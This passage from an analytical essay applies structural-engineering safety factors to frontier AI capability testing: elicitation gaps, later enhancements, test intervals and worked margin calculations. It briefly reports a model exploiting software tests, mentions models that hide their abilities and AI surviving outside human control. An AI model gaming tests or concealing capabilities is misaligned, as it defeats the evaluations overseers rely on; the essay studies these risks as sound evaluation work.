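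The margin for improvement after testing covers gains from methods that testers could not have used at the time, such as a tool released later or fine-tuning on the answers of a stronger model that nobody had trained yet. Anything they could have tried belongs to the elicitation gap. METR ran its 2024 experiments with GPT-4 partly to estimate the effect of such later work. It was concerned about the developer, who may keep improving the model until the next round of tests, and about malicious or reckless outsiders, especially if they steal the weights.

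### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, gave a name to the increase in effective compute that such a technique is worth, the compute-equivalent gain. If a developer trains a model as efficiently as possible with computation C, and would need C′ to reach the improved score without the technique, then:

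compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

For example, Toolformer is a small language model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had about 20 times as much training computation, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to more than 20 times the computation. Translation did not improve significantly, although one of the tools was a translator.

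Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They compared results in other researchers' papers, which usually gave them only a lower bound.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training computation) | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts and mathematics, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Looking up similar text | Up to 43 on one dataset, almost none on two others | Under 3.3% | Up to 1.1 times |
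| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one benchmark, about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Reasoning step by step | Over 9 on several benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| An agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on coding | None | 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |
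| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques studied had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1 percent as much computation as the original training. GPT-4's training computation cost an estimated $50 million, so 1 percent would be $500,000. Teaching GPT-3 to use a web browser took only about 0.01 percent of its training computation, which would be $5,000 at GPT-4's price. These figures leave out human labour, which can be expensive. One mathematics technique needed people to label 800,000 steps of reasoning.

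A large gain can mean that a technique is powerful, or that extra training barely raises the score on that test. The measure cannot be used if the plain model cannot do the task at all, since no amount of training lets a model browse the web without a browser. Researchers also tend to publish the benchmarks on which their technique does best. The gain from step-by-step reasoning was measured on a family of models whose largest member had too little training for its size, and Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains in more recent models. They have little confidence in any single figure but think the whole set indicates the typical size of an enhancement.

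The gains from several techniques probably do not multiply in full when the techniques are combined. If they did, ten techniques that each gave a fivefold gain would together give a gain of almost ten million times. Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns, but few papers report results for techniques both separately and together.

### Recent measurements on unchanged models

In METR's GPT-4 experiments, OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate by about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. Later work on models that already had good post-training has found much smaller gains. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no significant benefit from those two products, and it mentions three earlier checks on other models, none of which showed a major improvement.

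*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an essay critical of METR's methods, argues that much of the recent gain in real-world ability came from products such as Claude Code rather than better models. The two views may both be right. METR's tasks run without human help, while programmers usually check on these products as they work. METR noticed GPT-5 in Codex offering further help to a user who did not exist. An attacker would probably supervise the model too, so a test without a human could miss some of the improvement.

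Extra computation has a clearer effect. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25 percent, and that the latest models did even better on its hacking exercises with more than 100 million. Testers who can afford such budgets should use them during the test. Improvement after testing then comes from falling prices. On AISI's hacking exercises, the time horizon grew roughly as the budget to the power of 0.65, so if the price of computation halved, an attacker with the same money could lengthen the horizon by a factor of about 1.6. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, newer models benefit disproportionately from larger budgets. An allowance based on last year's model may therefore be too small for this year's.

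### One fixed model or a series of models

*Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (Lifland, Becker and Campos) separates the effect of better techniques on a fixed model from the effect of better models. Publicly visible progress combines the two. A margin meant to show that a particular finished model will stay below a threshold needs to cover only that model's improvement.

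The best-known growth rates combine progress from new training runs with improvements to existing models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the time horizon of leading models has doubled every 131 days since 2023. For hacking, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI has roughly halved its November 2025 estimate of an eight-month doubling time. A fixed model will probably improve more slowly, because it does not benefit from new training runs. Both rates are also based on hours of human work, not effective compute.

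A developer does need the combined rate if it wants one test to cover models it has not finished training, as tests did under the sixfold buffers of 2023 and 2024.

### How fast a fixed model improves

If a model's capability doubles every D months, a margin that has to last T months needs a factor of:

2^(T/D)

With a doubling time of four months, the required margin is a factor of 2.8 if tests are six months apart and a factor of 8 if they are twelve months apart. Neither factor includes an allowance for uncertainty about the doubling time.

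The four months are an illustration, and there is no good measurement to replace them. Lifland and colleagues made a rough estimate from techniques published between May 2020 and October 2023. They guessed what each technique would be worth on an average task and sorted the techniques into five groups, such as tools and prompting. They then combined the groups with a formula that counts the largest gain in full and discounts the others more and more heavily:

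total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

C₀ to C₄ are the gains of the five groups, from largest to smallest, and M is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how well they combine. By the end of the period, the gains were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. With the preferred M of 0.6, the combined gain is about 45,000. With 0.3 it is about 1,200, and with 0.8 it is about 2.4 million.

The growth rate depends less on M than the total does, but it still varies widely. The table shows the factor a margin would need at each rate.

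| Assumption | Growth per year | Doubling time | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, M = 0.3 | 4 times | 6.0 months | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Illustration | 8 times | 4.0 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8.0 |
| Lifland and colleagues, M = 0.6 | 10 times | 3.6 months | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Lifland and colleagues, M = 0.8 | 40 times | 2.3 months | 1.4 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 40 |

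Lifland and colleagues ask readers not to take their central figure too seriously. The techniques were tried on many models, some better suited to them than others. People also used more computation on enhancements over time, which makes the trend look steeper. But the estimate leaves out techniques whose gain nobody could quantify. Four months is a reasonable round figure within their range, but a cautious developer would allow for the fast end and use a factor of about 6 for six months.

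Lifland and colleagues also describe how to get a better figure. A researcher could run one model with many combinations of published techniques, whose code is often freely available. Using only the techniques that existed at the end of each year would give a growth rate for that model. This would take some engineering, but no new training run or theory.

A smooth trend also leaves out sudden gains. Barnett and Thiergart note that scores on some benchmarks rise steadily while the underlying model stays the same, and that better elicitation can also produce a jump, as the new scaffold for GPT-4 Turbo did on memory bugs. A simple model of growth includes both:

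factor = 2^(T/D) × J^N

J is the size of a jump and N is the number of jumps. If jumps occur at random, once every L months on average, the chance of at least one in T months is 1 − exp(−T/L).

Suppose that a jump multiplies effective compute by 5 and that one occurs every four years on average. Both numbers are invented, although a factor of 5 is modest compared with those in Davidson and colleagues' table. A model on sale for a year has a 22 percent chance of at least one jump and a 2.6 percent chance of two or more, so a design value that covers 95 percent of cases has to include one jump. With a doubling time of four months, a developer that tests every six months needs a factor of 14 (2.8 × 5), and one that tests once a year needs a factor of 40 (8 × 5).

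If jumps came only once every 20 years, the chance of one in a year would be just under 5 percent, and the developer could leave them out. The factor for six months would then fall from 14 back to 2.8. The result therefore depends heavily on how often rare events happen, and there is little data on that. The developer also has to exclude past jumps when it estimates the trend, or it will count them twice.

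It can be hard to tell a one-time jump from a change in the trend. AISI found that two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better at hacking than its trend predicted, and it could not say whether this was an isolated break or the start of faster growth. A developer that watches a fixed model will face the same question. The old margin still works after a one-time jump, once the developer has retested, but every later margin has to be larger if growth has become faster.

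### Hosted models and published weights

For a hosted model, which people can use only through the developer's service, the reference period lasts until the developer can retest the model and restrict or withdraw it. Outsiders can improve the model only in ways the service allows. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers could use a smaller buffer if they monitored use of the model and blocked risky enhancements, for example by restricting features or limiting how often someone can use it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that better scaffolding can make new safeguards necessary even when the model has not changed.

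Theft of the weights would end this control. If the design value has to cover 95 percent of cases, a 2 percent chance of theft during the reference period takes up two-fifths of the 5 percent that can be left uncovered. A developer that puts the chance of theft above 5 percent should set the margin as if it had already published the weights.

Nobody can recall published weights, and people will be able to apply every technique invented later to the model. At a doubling every four months, the margin would have to be a factor of 64 to cover two years and more than 32,000 to cover five. Such growth cannot continue indefinitely on one model. Lifland and colleagues consider it practically impossible for any enhancement to make GPT-2, a model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore needs to estimate the most that enhancements could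 ever add, and the rate at which they arrive matters much less. Experiments on old models would also help show whether the gains are levelling off.

The period may also end in practice once a more capable model is freely available, because attackers then have little reason to keep improving the old one. But a developer that relies on this assumes that someone else will release a more dangerous model. This reasoning has the same weakness as the marginal risk arguments that companies make about their competitors.

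Structural engineers design for a chosen service life, often 50 years for a building, and allow for deterioration. A structure's strength falls as steel rusts and concrete cracks, while its loads stay roughly the same. With an AI model, the threshold stays fixed while the capability users can reach rises, at a rate far harder to predict than corrosion. A closer parallel is a bridge whose traffic gets heavier every year. Its owner can inspect it, strengthen it, ban heavy lorries or close it, and a developer has similar options with a hosted model. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can no longer withdraw or repair the copies other people hold.

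### Shorter intervals or larger margins

A developer with a hosted model can test it more often or keep a larger margin. Testing more often reduces the factor for the trend, but only up to a point, because testing and responding take time. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation, which involves about 1,000 runs. If testing takes two weeks and installing safeguards or withdrawing the model takes a month, the margin has to cover the interval between tests plus six weeks. With a four-month doubling time, the factor is 3.7 for testing every six months, 1.5 for monthly testing and 1.3 for continuous testing.

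The best interval balances the cost of tests against the cost of the margin. Let each test cost k, and let each doubling of the margin cost m per year in unnecessary safeguards and delayed releases. With an interval of T months, the yearly cost is:

12k/T + m × T/D

The yearly cost is lowest when the interval between tests is T = √(12kD/m). In an invented example, a test costs $200,000 (k), doubling the margin costs $2.4 million a year (m), and D is four months. The best interval is then two months, at a yearly cost of $2.4 million. Testing every six months would cost $4 million a year, mostly because of the larger margin, and testing every month would cost $3 million. If research sped up so that D fell to one month, the best interval would be one month.

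The comparison is different for jumps. Testing more often does not make a jump less likely, but it shortens the time a model spends above the threshold without anyone knowing. With the same six weeks for testing and response, a jump at a random moment leaves the model exposed for an average of 4.5 months if the developer tests every six months, and 2 months if it tests monthly. The developer can shorten the exposure further by retesting as soon as a promising new technique becomes public, whatever the schedule. It cannot do this for techniques that attackers keep secret, so the margin still has to include some allowance for jumps.

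Testing more often also helps only if the tests are updated. A fixed model will get about the same score every time on the same test with the same scaffold, no matter how much outsiders have improved their methods. Testers therefore have to bring in the newest tools and techniques each time, which may take longer than the test itself. Anthropic lengthened its own testing interval to allow for this work.

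In Bova and colleagues' model of missed crossings, the benefit of repeated testing depends heavily on whether the tests' errors are independent. Say a model crosses the threshold just after a test and then doubles in capability every four months, and the tests have a sensitivity of 1 per doubling. A single test six months later would miss the crossing 22 percent of the time. Three tests, one every two months, would all miss it only 5 percent of the time if their errors were independent. If all three had the same blind spots, the two extra tests would leave the chance of a miss at 22 percent.

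Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer add safeguards or withdraw the model, so a shorter interval between tests cannot replace a larger margin. A retest might still warn governments or gene-synthesis companies that the model has become more dangerous, in time for them to strengthen their own defences.

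## Combining the margins in a worked example

A developer that has estimated each allowance separately still has to combine them into one margin. Multiplying several very cautious figures would give a much larger margin than the developer's target failure probability requires. The structural method instead combines the allowances in a single limit state, which can also include a fourth uncertainty, the position of the threshold itself. All the inputs in this example are invented, though they are roughly the size the evidence suggests, and the resulting margins are not suitable for a real model.

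### The capability limit state

The check against a threshold multiplies the measured capability by a factor for each source of error. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the limit state becomes:

g = T − (s + e + d + c)

Every quantity is a natural logarithm on one scale of capability:

- s is the measured capability.
- e is the evaluation error, the difference between s and what a perfect test would show with the same prompts and tools.
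- d is the elicitation gap at the time of testing.
- c is the improvement between the test and the end of the reference period.
- T is the threshold.

The judgement that the model is below the threshold is wrong if g is zero or negative. On this scale, a difference of 0.7 is a factor of 2, and a difference of 2.3 is a factor of 10. Four of the five variables are uncertain. The exception is the score s, because it is the number that the testers wrote down.

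The size of d depends on whose efforts it has to cover. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the right amount of elicitation effort an open question. It considers having testers put in more effort than an attacker would, but describes this as probably too conservative. In the limit state, testers can put in less effort than the attacker as long as d covers the difference.

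### Choosing a scale

Effective compute is the natural scale for this calculation because researchers have already expressed many post-training enhancements in it, their gains multiply, and the sixfold buffers of 2023 and 2024 used it. Its weakness is that tests give a score, and someone has to work out how much training would have produced that score.

Task length is easier to measure. A logarithmic scale also suits it, because METR found that human times for the same task vary by about the same ratio whether the task is short or long. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, found that horizons can differ by a large factor depending on the kind of task and on which people were timed.

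The scoring rules can matter even more. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR's estimate for that model ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treats the model's attempts to cheat. This factor of 24 is far larger than any reasonable allowance for chance error. A developer has to settle such rules before it can use the scale.

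A threshold in task length must also specify how reliable the model has to be. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model released in November 2025, gives a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes at 50 percent success but about 30 minutes at 80 percent. A threshold for replacing research staff probably calls for high reliability, but METR does not report horizons at 99 percent because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

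A 50-fold margin cannot be applied directly to a success rate, because a model that solves 20 percent of the tasks cannot solve 50 times as many. The odds of success have no upper limit, and under METR's curve they rise with a power of the time horizon. The two horizons for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max imply a power of about 0.82, so a 50-fold longer horizon multiplies the odds by about 25. On a task where the model now succeeds 1 percent of the time, its success rate would rise to 20 percent. A developer that wanted to keep users' success rate below 20 percent with a 50-fold margin on the horizon would have to show that its own testers succeeded no more than 1 percent of the time, which takes about 300 consecutive failures.

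Every input has to be on the same scale, whichever one the developer picks. Suppose the standard deviation of e is 0.35 in the logarithm of the time horizon, and doubling the horizon takes four times the effective compute. The standard deviation is then 0.70 in the logarithm of effective compute.

### Why the threshold is uncertain

T corresponds to strength in structural design. An engineer can measure the strength of steel by testing it, but a developer has only a written description of T. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives the cybersecurity example of a model that, from inside a company's network, can write malicious code and spread to other machines with a high probability of going undetected by standard security products. Experts could reasonably disagree about how high the probability must be and which products count. The paper calls for thresholds clear enough for experts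 to agree on whether a model has exceeded them, but acknowledges that the ability to define such thresholds varies.

A developer can measure the disagreement by asking experts where on the scale a model would first meet the description. Suppose five of them answer 30, 40, 60, 90 and 130 units of effective compute. The geometric mean is 61, which the developer might round to a nominal threshold of 60. The standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.59.

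If the threshold is supposed to mark the point where risk becomes unacceptable, its position is also uncertain because risk estimates are unreliable, as Koessler and colleagues warn. Suppose an estimate is within a factor of ten of the true risk in 95 percent of cases, and risk rises with the square of capability. The capability at which risk reaches the limit is then uncertain by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, which corresponds to another standard deviation of 0.6. The worked example leaves out this uncertainty because failure here means only that a model reaches the threshold as its developer wrote it.

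### The margin for each target

The inputs, in natural-log units of effective compute, are:

| Uncertain quantity | Mean | Standard deviation | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation error, e | 0 | 0.35 | Within a factor of 2 either way in 95% of cases |
| Elicitation gap, d | 0.7 | 0.5 | Users typically get twice as much as the testers |
| Later improvement, c | 0.9 | 0.5 | Typically a factor of 2.5, or about five months' growth at a doubling every four months |
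| Threshold, T | Nominal value | 0.6 | Within a factor of about 3 either way in 95% of cases |

The calculation assumes that the four quantities are independent and normally distributed on this scale. The normal distribution is not quite right for d, because it gives an 8 percent chance that users get less out of the model than the testers did. This has little effect on the margin, which depends on the other end of the distribution.

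The means of e, d and c add up to 1.6. The combined standard deviation is:

√(0.35² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 0.6²) = √0.9825 = 0.991

To reach a reliability index of β, the score has to lie below the nominal threshold by:

margin = 1.6 + 0.991 × β

Taking the exponential of this gives a factor. The table also gives the highest passing score for a nominal threshold of 60 units, and how long models would take to cross the gap if effective compute grew ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration of normal progress.

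| Target failure probability | β | Required factor | Highest passing score | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 18 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 50 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 106 | 0.57 | 2.1 |

The factor of 50 is large because it combines a factor of 5, or exp(1.6), for changes the developer expects with a factor of 10 for uncertainty. The developer expects that users will typically get twice as much out of the model and that later techniques will add a factor of 2.5. A developer who corrected only for these changes would be wrong half the time.

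The last column shows how much earlier a developer would have to install its safeguards. At that pace, models would take almost two years to cross a 50-fold gap, so the margin is a large burden. But tightening the target from a 10 percent chance of failure to 0.1 percent adds only about ten months. Most of the lead time comes from having any margin that corrects the bias and covers the uncertainty.

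### Splitting the margin into partial factors

The sensitivity factor of each quantity is its standard deviation divided by 0.991. Each partial factor then covers the quantity's mean, if it has one, plus its share of the required reliability. For the elicitation gap, the sensitivity factor is 0.5 ÷ 0.991 = 0.504, and with a β of 2.33 the partial factor is:

exp(0.7 + 0.504 × 2.33 × 0.5) ≈ 3.6

The same calculation for all four gives:

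| Quantity | Sensitivity factor | Share of the variance | Partial factor at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation error | 0.35 | 12% | 1.33 |
| Elicitation gap | 0.50 | 25% | 3.6 |
| Later improvement | 0.50 | 25% | 4.4 |
| Threshold | 0.61 | 37% | 2.3 |

The four factors multiply to 50. A model that only just passes scores 1.2 units. The factor for evaluation error raises this to 1.6, the factor for elicitation raises it to 5.8, and the factor for later improvement raises it to 26. The factor on the threshold lowers the threshold from 60 to the same 26. This is the design point, the most likely way for the judgement to fail. It combines four events that are each unremarkable: the test result is a little too low, users do rather better than expected, research moves faster than expected, and the real threshold is less than half the nominal one.

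If the developer instead gave each quantity its own 99 percent allowance and multiplied the four, it would need a factor of about 460. Its failure probability would then be about 1 in 420,000 instead of its target of 1 in 100. At ninefold growth, the extra margin would require safeguards another year earlier. The developer runs a real risk of adding this much margin when four teams each set one allowance and each wants to be safe.

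The margin depends heavily on the spread of the inputs. The table shows the factor required at 1 percent if one standard deviation changes and everything else stays the same.

| Standard deviation that changes | Halved | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation error | 44 | 74 |
| Elicitation gap | 39 | 106 |
| Later improvement | 39 | 106 |
| Threshold | 35 | 140 |

Making the test twice as precise reduces the margin only from 50 to 44. Agreeing on what the threshold means would reduce it more and requires no computing. Better elicitation would reduce both the typical gap and the scatter, and halving both would bring the margin down to 28.

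The first row also applies if the 0.35 was actually measured in hours and a doubling of the horizon takes four times the compute. The right factor is then 74, not 50.

### What a sixfold buffer would achieve

The same formula run backwards gives the failure probability of an existing buffer. The logarithm of 6 is 1.79, barely more than the 1.6 that the developer expects to need on average. The result depends on what the buffer has to cover:

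| Uncertainties the sixfold buffer has to cover | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Later improvement | 4% |
| Later improvement and evaluation error | 7% |
| Later improvement, evaluation error and elicitation gap | 40% |
| All of these and the threshold | 42% |

Including the elicitation gap causes the jump, mainly because of the gap's mean. A typical doubling from better elicitation and a typical 2.5-fold improvement afterwards use up five-sixths of the buffer, even without bad luck. Uncertainty in the threshold then adds almost nothing, because the threshold is about as likely to be lower than expected as higher, and little of the buffer remains.

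Whether a buffer is large enough depends heavily on its purpose. On these inputs, a factor of 6 is reasonable for one of the purposes Anthropic gave for its buffer, but not for all of them. The 42 percent failure probability is not an estimate for Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's buffer, because the inputs are invented and the figure applies to a model that scores exactly at the limit. On the same inputs, a model that scored a third of the limit would have a margin of 18 and a failure probability of 10 percent.

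### The closest published calculations

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max appears to come closest to such a calculation for a real model. METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's models could become dangerous within about six months, either by greatly speeding up AI research or by surviving on their own outside human control. It used bootstrapping to draw many plausible pairs of current time horizon and growth rate, then projected each pair forward. It also moved the starting date back by 60 days, in case OpenAI already had equally capable models in house. Then it took the 97.5th percentile of the results.

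METR projected a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026, about five times the measured horizon. It judged that most reasonable extrapolations would stay below 20 hours, and that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short to pose either danger. The 20-hour figure works like a design value for the threshold because the true threshold is probably higher, though METR did not say how probable this is.

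The fivefold allowance covers evaluation error and growth. With the invented inputs, an allowance for e and c at the same 97.5 percent would be a factor of 8, and adding the elicitation gap would raise it to 23. METR addressed elicitation with arguments instead of a numerical allowance. OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, and METR noted that agents usually do worse in real settings than on benchmarks. These are good reasons to use a smaller factor, but a reader cannot tell how much smaller. The projection also covers a series of models rather than the one finished model in the worked example.

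Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 12-hour horizon, twice that of the leading model two months before, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. This does not contradict METR, because Opus 4.6 is not an OpenAI model, but it came close to the cautious projection two months early. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later stayed below the figure projected for April, but only under METR's standard scoring, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* says counts the model's exploits as failures.

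Bova and colleagues' model of missed crossings also produces a failure probability, although it does not derive partial factors. Its numbers are illustrative too. They found it hard to infer how sensitive the tests were in published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, partly because testers combine several sets of tasks into one judgement. Company frameworks provide even less information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* asks one company for the forecasting exercises that would show whether its safety buffer is wide enough.

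### One set of factors for several thresholds

With one model and one threshold, splitting the margin into several factors does not affect the decision, which depends only on their product. Sørensen makes the same point about a structure with one factor on strength and one on load. The capability limit state also lacks the varying mix of loads that makes partial factors useful for beams. All four factors multiply the same score, so a fixed set of four would be equivalent to a single safety factor.

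Partial factors become useful here if each one has different values for different cases. A rule might have one factor for thresholds determined by trials with human users and a larger one for thresholds based on expert judgement. It might also have one factor for hosted models that the developer retests monthly and another for models that it retests about every four months.

Suppose a code writer wants a 1 percent failure probability in all four combinations. The standard deviation of T is 0.3 with trials and 0.6 without. Later improvement has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.25 with monthly testing, and a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5 otherwise. Evaluation error and the elicitation gap are unchanged. As in a structural calibration, the code writer searches for the factors that minimise the squared deviations of β from 2.33.

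The best single factor is 26. The best graded set of factors, after rounding, is 1.33 for evaluation error, 3.6 for elicitation, 2.1 or 4.5 for later improvement, and 1.6 or 2.3 for the threshold.

| Threshold rests on | Retesting | Factor needed for 1% | Failure probability with a single factor of 26 | Product of the graded factors | Failure probability with graded factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
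| Trials | Monthly | 16 | 0.1% | 16 | 1.0% |
| Judgement | Monthly | 24 | 0.8% | 23 | 1.1% |
| Trials | Every four months | 35 | 2.5% | 34 | 1.1% |
| Judgement | Every four months | 50 | 4.7% | 50 | 1.0% |

With the single factor, the least reliable combination is more than 30 times as likely to fail as the most reliable one. Using six graded numbers instead removes nearly all of that difference. It also gives the developer a reason to improve its evidence, because running trials or testing more often then reduces its margin, which neither would do under a single factor.

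The factors for elicitation could also have grades, with a lower one for AI research than for biological weapons. But every new grade needs data to justify it, and a company could be tempted to claim the lower grade without the data to support it. A code would have to state what evidence each grade requires, such as the number of participants in a trial.

### Measuring the inputs by retesting old models

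The most direct way to replace the invented inputs is to find out how wrong the original test results were for models that have been in use for some time. This would supply the record of "historical accuracy" that the EU Code mentions.

METR has published retests of this kind, though for a different purpose. In January 2026 it reran 14 released models on a larger set of tasks with new testing software. For seven of them, METR gives the old and new time horizons side by side:

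| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 1.55 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 1.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | 1.07 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | 0.65 |

The standard deviation of the logarithm of these ratios is 0.45. If the two tests had independent errors of the same size, each test's error would have a standard deviation of 0.45 ÷ √2, or 0.32, which is close to the invented 0.35. The true error is probably larger, because 155 of the 228 tasks in the new set were also in the old one, and any error the two tests share cancels out in the ratios. The changes were also systematic. Results for all five newer models, the ones whose thresholds matter, rose by an average of 23 percent.

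These retests changed the tasks more than the methods, so they mainly measure e. To measure d, testers have to keep the tasks the same and change how they use the model. METR did this when it compared scaffolds. For Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code and METR's scaffold nearly tied, with Claude Code ahead in 50.7 percent of the bootstrap samples. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did much worse in Codex, where its horizon was under an hour, than in METR's scaffold, where it was 2 hours 42 minutes, although METR could not use exactly the same tasks for both. A tester who had tried only Codex would have underestimated the horizon by a factor of at least 2.7.

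Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a public leaderboard of AI agents and also found that the choice of scaffold can, in some cases, matter nearly as much as the choice of model. A standard deviation of 0.5 for the elicitation gap may therefore be too large for a tester that tries several scaffolds and too small for one that does not.

A full retest would separate d from c by date:

1. Repeat the original test with the original methods, to check that the score is reproducible.
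2. Repeat it with the best methods that were available when the developer tested the model. The gain is the elicitation gap.
3. Repeat it with the best methods that appeared during the reference period. The further gain is the later improvement.

Suppose a developer does this for six old models and finds that later methods multiplied their capability by 1.3, 1.7, 2.2, 2.8, 3.6 and 5. The logarithms have a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.49, almost the same as the invented inputs for c. Without a correction for the small sample, these values give a partial factor of 4.5. The formula that the Eurocode applies to small numbers of tests raises it modestly, to 5.1, but the factor is then based on measurements instead of a guess.

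Older models fail plenty of tasks, so a test that is useless for the newest models can still measure how much a better scaffold adds to an older one. But the newest models may respond differently to a better scaffold, as they do to larger computing budgets. Old models may also be unavailable. METR retested only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the weights of its old models and the records of how it tested them.

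The EU Code could supply some of the testers. Under Measure 3.5 of the European Commission's chapter, a company that signs must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model after release, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company can skip this if the model counts as similarly safe to an older one. The measure does not require the evaluators to repeat the company's original tests with newer methods, but their access would allow them to.

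Pooling the results would help most. If ten companies each retested six models and reported the ratios to the AI Office, the sample would grow from 6 to 60 and the correction for small sample size would almost disappear. The companies would have to reveal only how far each original result was from the later one, not the dangerous tasks or the techniques.

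## Errors that partial factors do not cover

Retesting old models would improve the inputs to partial factors, but a factor covers only the uncertainties included in its limit state. The capability limit state has no term for a grader that rejects every correct answer, or for a model that hides what it can do. Structural engineers have the same problem with missing bolts and wrong drawings, which they call gross errors and guard against by other means.

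### Gross errors in buildings

In January 2003, two roof trusses at the Ballerup Arena, a cycling track in Denmark, collapsed with no snow on them. That winter, part of an exhibition hall roof in Finland collapsed two weeks after the hall opened, under a quarter of the design snow load. In *Design of Safe Timber Structures*, Frühwald, Serrano and colleagues (2007) trace the Danish collapse to several mistakes in the structural analysis. The Finnish collapse began in a joint with 7 of its 33 steel dowels in place. If strength is proportional to the number of dowels, the joint had 21 percent of its intended strength, and making up the difference would have required an extra safety factor of nearly 5.

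They also reproduce a survey by Walker, which sorts failures by their prime cause:

| Prime cause | Share of failures | Could larger safety factors have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudged loads, or misjudged behaviour of the structure or its connections | 43% | No |
| Poor erection procedure | 13% | No |
| Breach of the contract documents | 9% | No |
| Serious mistakes in calculations and drawings | 7% | No |
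| Unforeseeable misuse, sabotage, catastrophe or deterioration | 7% | No |
| Other gross errors | 11% | No |
| Poor materials and workmanship | 4% | Yes |
| Inaccurate design assumptions | 3% | Yes |
| Foreseeable deterioration | 3% | Yes |
| Unfavourable loads | 0% | Yes |

Failures from bad luck may be rare because the factors work, so the zero in the last row does not show that engineers could drop the factors on loads. But larger factors would have prevented at most about one failure in ten.

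Frühwald and colleagues warn that all such surveys are incomplete and biased, because the people involved often have reasons to hide the facts. The surveys still agree that human error is the main cause of structural failures. *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* (Ren, Terwel and van Gelder, 2023) reports that many studies attribute 60 to 90 percent of failures to it. *Structural failure in large-span timber structures* (2018), which covers 230 cases, found that heavy snow sometimes triggered a failure but was not the cause. Ren and colleagues accept that a generous margin absorbs some mistakes, but the margin does not change how often people make mistakes or how large those mistakes are.

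### Checking, robustness and proof loading

Formichi (2025) points out in *The Second Generation Eurocodes* that the new Eurocode for the basis of design makes no allowance for gross human errors. An annex covers them separately, with guidance on checking designs and inspecting construction. In the first-generation code, BSI's *EN 1990:2002* (2002), Annex B sets the level of checking according to the consequences of failure. The designer of a farm building may check their own work, but someone else has to check the design of an office building, and a separate organisation has to check the design of a grandstand. Inspection during construction follows the same three grades.

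Under Annex B, engineers can also raise the load factors for a grandstand by 10 percent, but the extra checking is normally preferred. The Finnish roof shows why, because 10 percent more strength would not have saved it.

Checkers miss errors too, so engineers also aim for robustness, meaning that an unforeseen event should not cause damage out of proportion to its cause. The classic failure of robustness is Ronan Point, a London tower block where a gas explosion in one flat brought down an entire corner of the building in 1968.

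A third defence is proof loading, in which engineers put a known load on a finished structure before anyone uses it. Nowak (1979), in *Effect of Human Error on Structural Safety*, discusses it alongside inspection, adjusted safety factors and error-proof design. Proof loading can reveal a weakness whatever its cause. A test at half the design snow load would have broken the Finnish joint while the hall was still empty. But proof loading cannot reveal a weakness that develops later, such as the deterioration of glue in damp air that contributed to the fatal collapse of an ice rink roof in Bad Reichenhall, Germany.

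### Whether probabilities should replace safety factors

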